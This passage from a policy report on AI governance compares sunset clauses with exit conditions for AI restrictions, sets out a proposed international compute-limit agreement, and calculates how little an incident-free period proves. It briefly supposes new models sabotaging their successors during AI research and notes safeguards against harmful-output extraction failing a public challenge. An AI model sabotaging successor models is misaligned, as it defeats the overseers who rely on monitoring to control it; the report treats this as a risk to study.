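Finke sees two further problems with fixed dates. Companies that expect a restriction to end can use the time to prepare for faster development, and everyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to lobby. The AI Futures Project worries about leftover computing power, which it calls "dry tinder". If an international agreement kept large amounts of it away from capability research, companies could use all of it when the agreement collapsed, and the resulting burst of progress would cancel some of the time gained. Relaxing the limits in steps would reduce this danger, but only if the agreement lasted long enough to reach the later steps.

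An exit condition prevents a premature end by keeping the restriction until somebody shows that it is no longer needed. But the condition may never be met. Westover's argument that nobody knows how to prove a dangerously capable model safe applies here too. Requiring several conditions at once makes an exit even less likely. If each of three independent conditions has a 70% chance of being met within five years, the chance that all three are met by then is 34%.

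Drafters also have to name who decides whether the conditions have been met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes the end of its prohibition depend on scientific agreement and public support, but doesn't name anyone to decide when there is enough of either. A company waiting to resume development would want a lenient decision-maker, while someone who opposed superintelligence in principle would want one who would never lift the prohibition.

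A precise test would leave the judge less discretion, but it might not measure safety. Finke describes an attempt to make a model resist people trying to extract harmful output. In 3,000 hours of testing, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases, although many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A rule that ended restrictions if no tester succeeded on all ten in the first trial would have ended them for a model whose safeguards then failed in the public challenge.

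If the people deciding whether to lift a restriction cannot agree, it ends under a sunset clause but stays under an exit condition. People who mainly fear an irreversible disaster will therefore prefer an exit condition, while people who mainly fear permanent government control or losing the benefits of AI will prefer a sunset clause. As a compromise, a drafter can let a restriction continue past its expiry date, but only for a limited period and only if a regulator publishes evidence that the danger remains. This gives the regulator more time but still requires a decision.

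### A plan for leaving an international agreement

Finke's July 2026 paper considers how an agreement between the NATO countries and China might end. The agreement would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI. The parties would raise the limit in steps, and each increase would require that a "relaxation condition" be met first.

Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one, and found none that stated what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. Their provisions for ending obligations mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early. Treaties with fixed terms have had mixed results. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, was two days from expiring when the two countries extended it by five years. Russia later suspended its participation,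 and the treaty has now expired. By contrast, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years, extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Finke rated possible conditions by whether they track the real risk, whether the parties can verify them, whether they leave countries enough control over their own affairs, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks real risk | Can be verified | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
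|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| None, so the limit stays unless all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

No condition rates high on every criterion. Finke gives the most weight to how well a condition tracks the real risk, which favors preparedness, but does not think anyone can yet specify how much preparedness is enough. An expert council could decide, but one government might care most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and neither would want to hand the decision to outsiders.

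The paper therefore recommends a limit that starts immediately and runs for five years, while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. The parties must accept these conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. In an emergency, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. The quickest anyone has built a frontier data center is about four months, so the parties would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

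This plan resembles the ozone agreements, in which countries first promised to cooperate on research and settled the limits later. Finke puts the limits first and leaves the details of the exit for later, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. The organization would also have five years of evidence about how safety research progresses under the limit.

The plan's weak point is the deadline. An extension requires agreement, so a government that wants the limit to end can reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase might require the consent of only some parties. That would make it harder for one country to block a sensible condition, but an outvoted country might withdraw.

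A national pacing law is simpler in this respect because a legislature can always repeal it. Its drafters could still borrow the idea of a restriction that takes effect before anyone has decided what condition would end it. They would need a deadline for writing that condition and a rule for what happens if the agency misses the deadline, which the history of the cyber incident law suggests it might.

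### What a quiet period proves

Finke considers time without incidents weak evidence that a restriction can safely be relaxed, though it is an attractive exit condition because it is easy to measure. A short calculation supports Finke's judgment.

Suppose that the chance of an incident is r in every month and that the months are independent. The probability of n quiet months in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this probability to 5%. The answer is the 95% upper bound on the monthly rate:

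r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 24 quiet months, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 12% a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in the following year would be 78%. The true rate may be much lower, but the quiet period alone is not enough to establish that. Lowering the bound to 1% a month, the level that the AI Futures Project suggested for existential risk, would take about 300 quiet months, or 25 years.

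The evidence is even weaker if companies conceal incidents. If they report only a third of them, 24 months without a report are consistent with a true incident rate of about 35% a month.

A quiet period can rule out a high rate of incidents. If incidents happened in half of all months, the chance of 24 quiet months in a row would be less than one in 16 million. After such a period, people could be confident that frequent minor failures had become rarer, provided that companies were still looking for incidents and reporting them. They still couldn't conclude that a rare catastrophe was unlikely.

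A record made under restrictions is also weak evidence of what would happen without them. Suppose that a law bars new models from AI research and two years pass without any model sabotaging its successor. No new model had the opportunity, so the record cannot show what models would do if they had one. Models would also have become more capable by the end of the two years, while most of the record would come from older ones.

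Raising a limit in steps partly solves this problem, because each step produces evidence under slightly looser conditions. A regulator might first let a few new models do a small share of a company's AI research under close monitoring, and look for attempts at sabotage before allowing more. But waiting for a record without incidents at every step would be slow. Five steps of 24 months each would take ten years, and the record from the last step would still be consistent with an incident rate of 12% a month.
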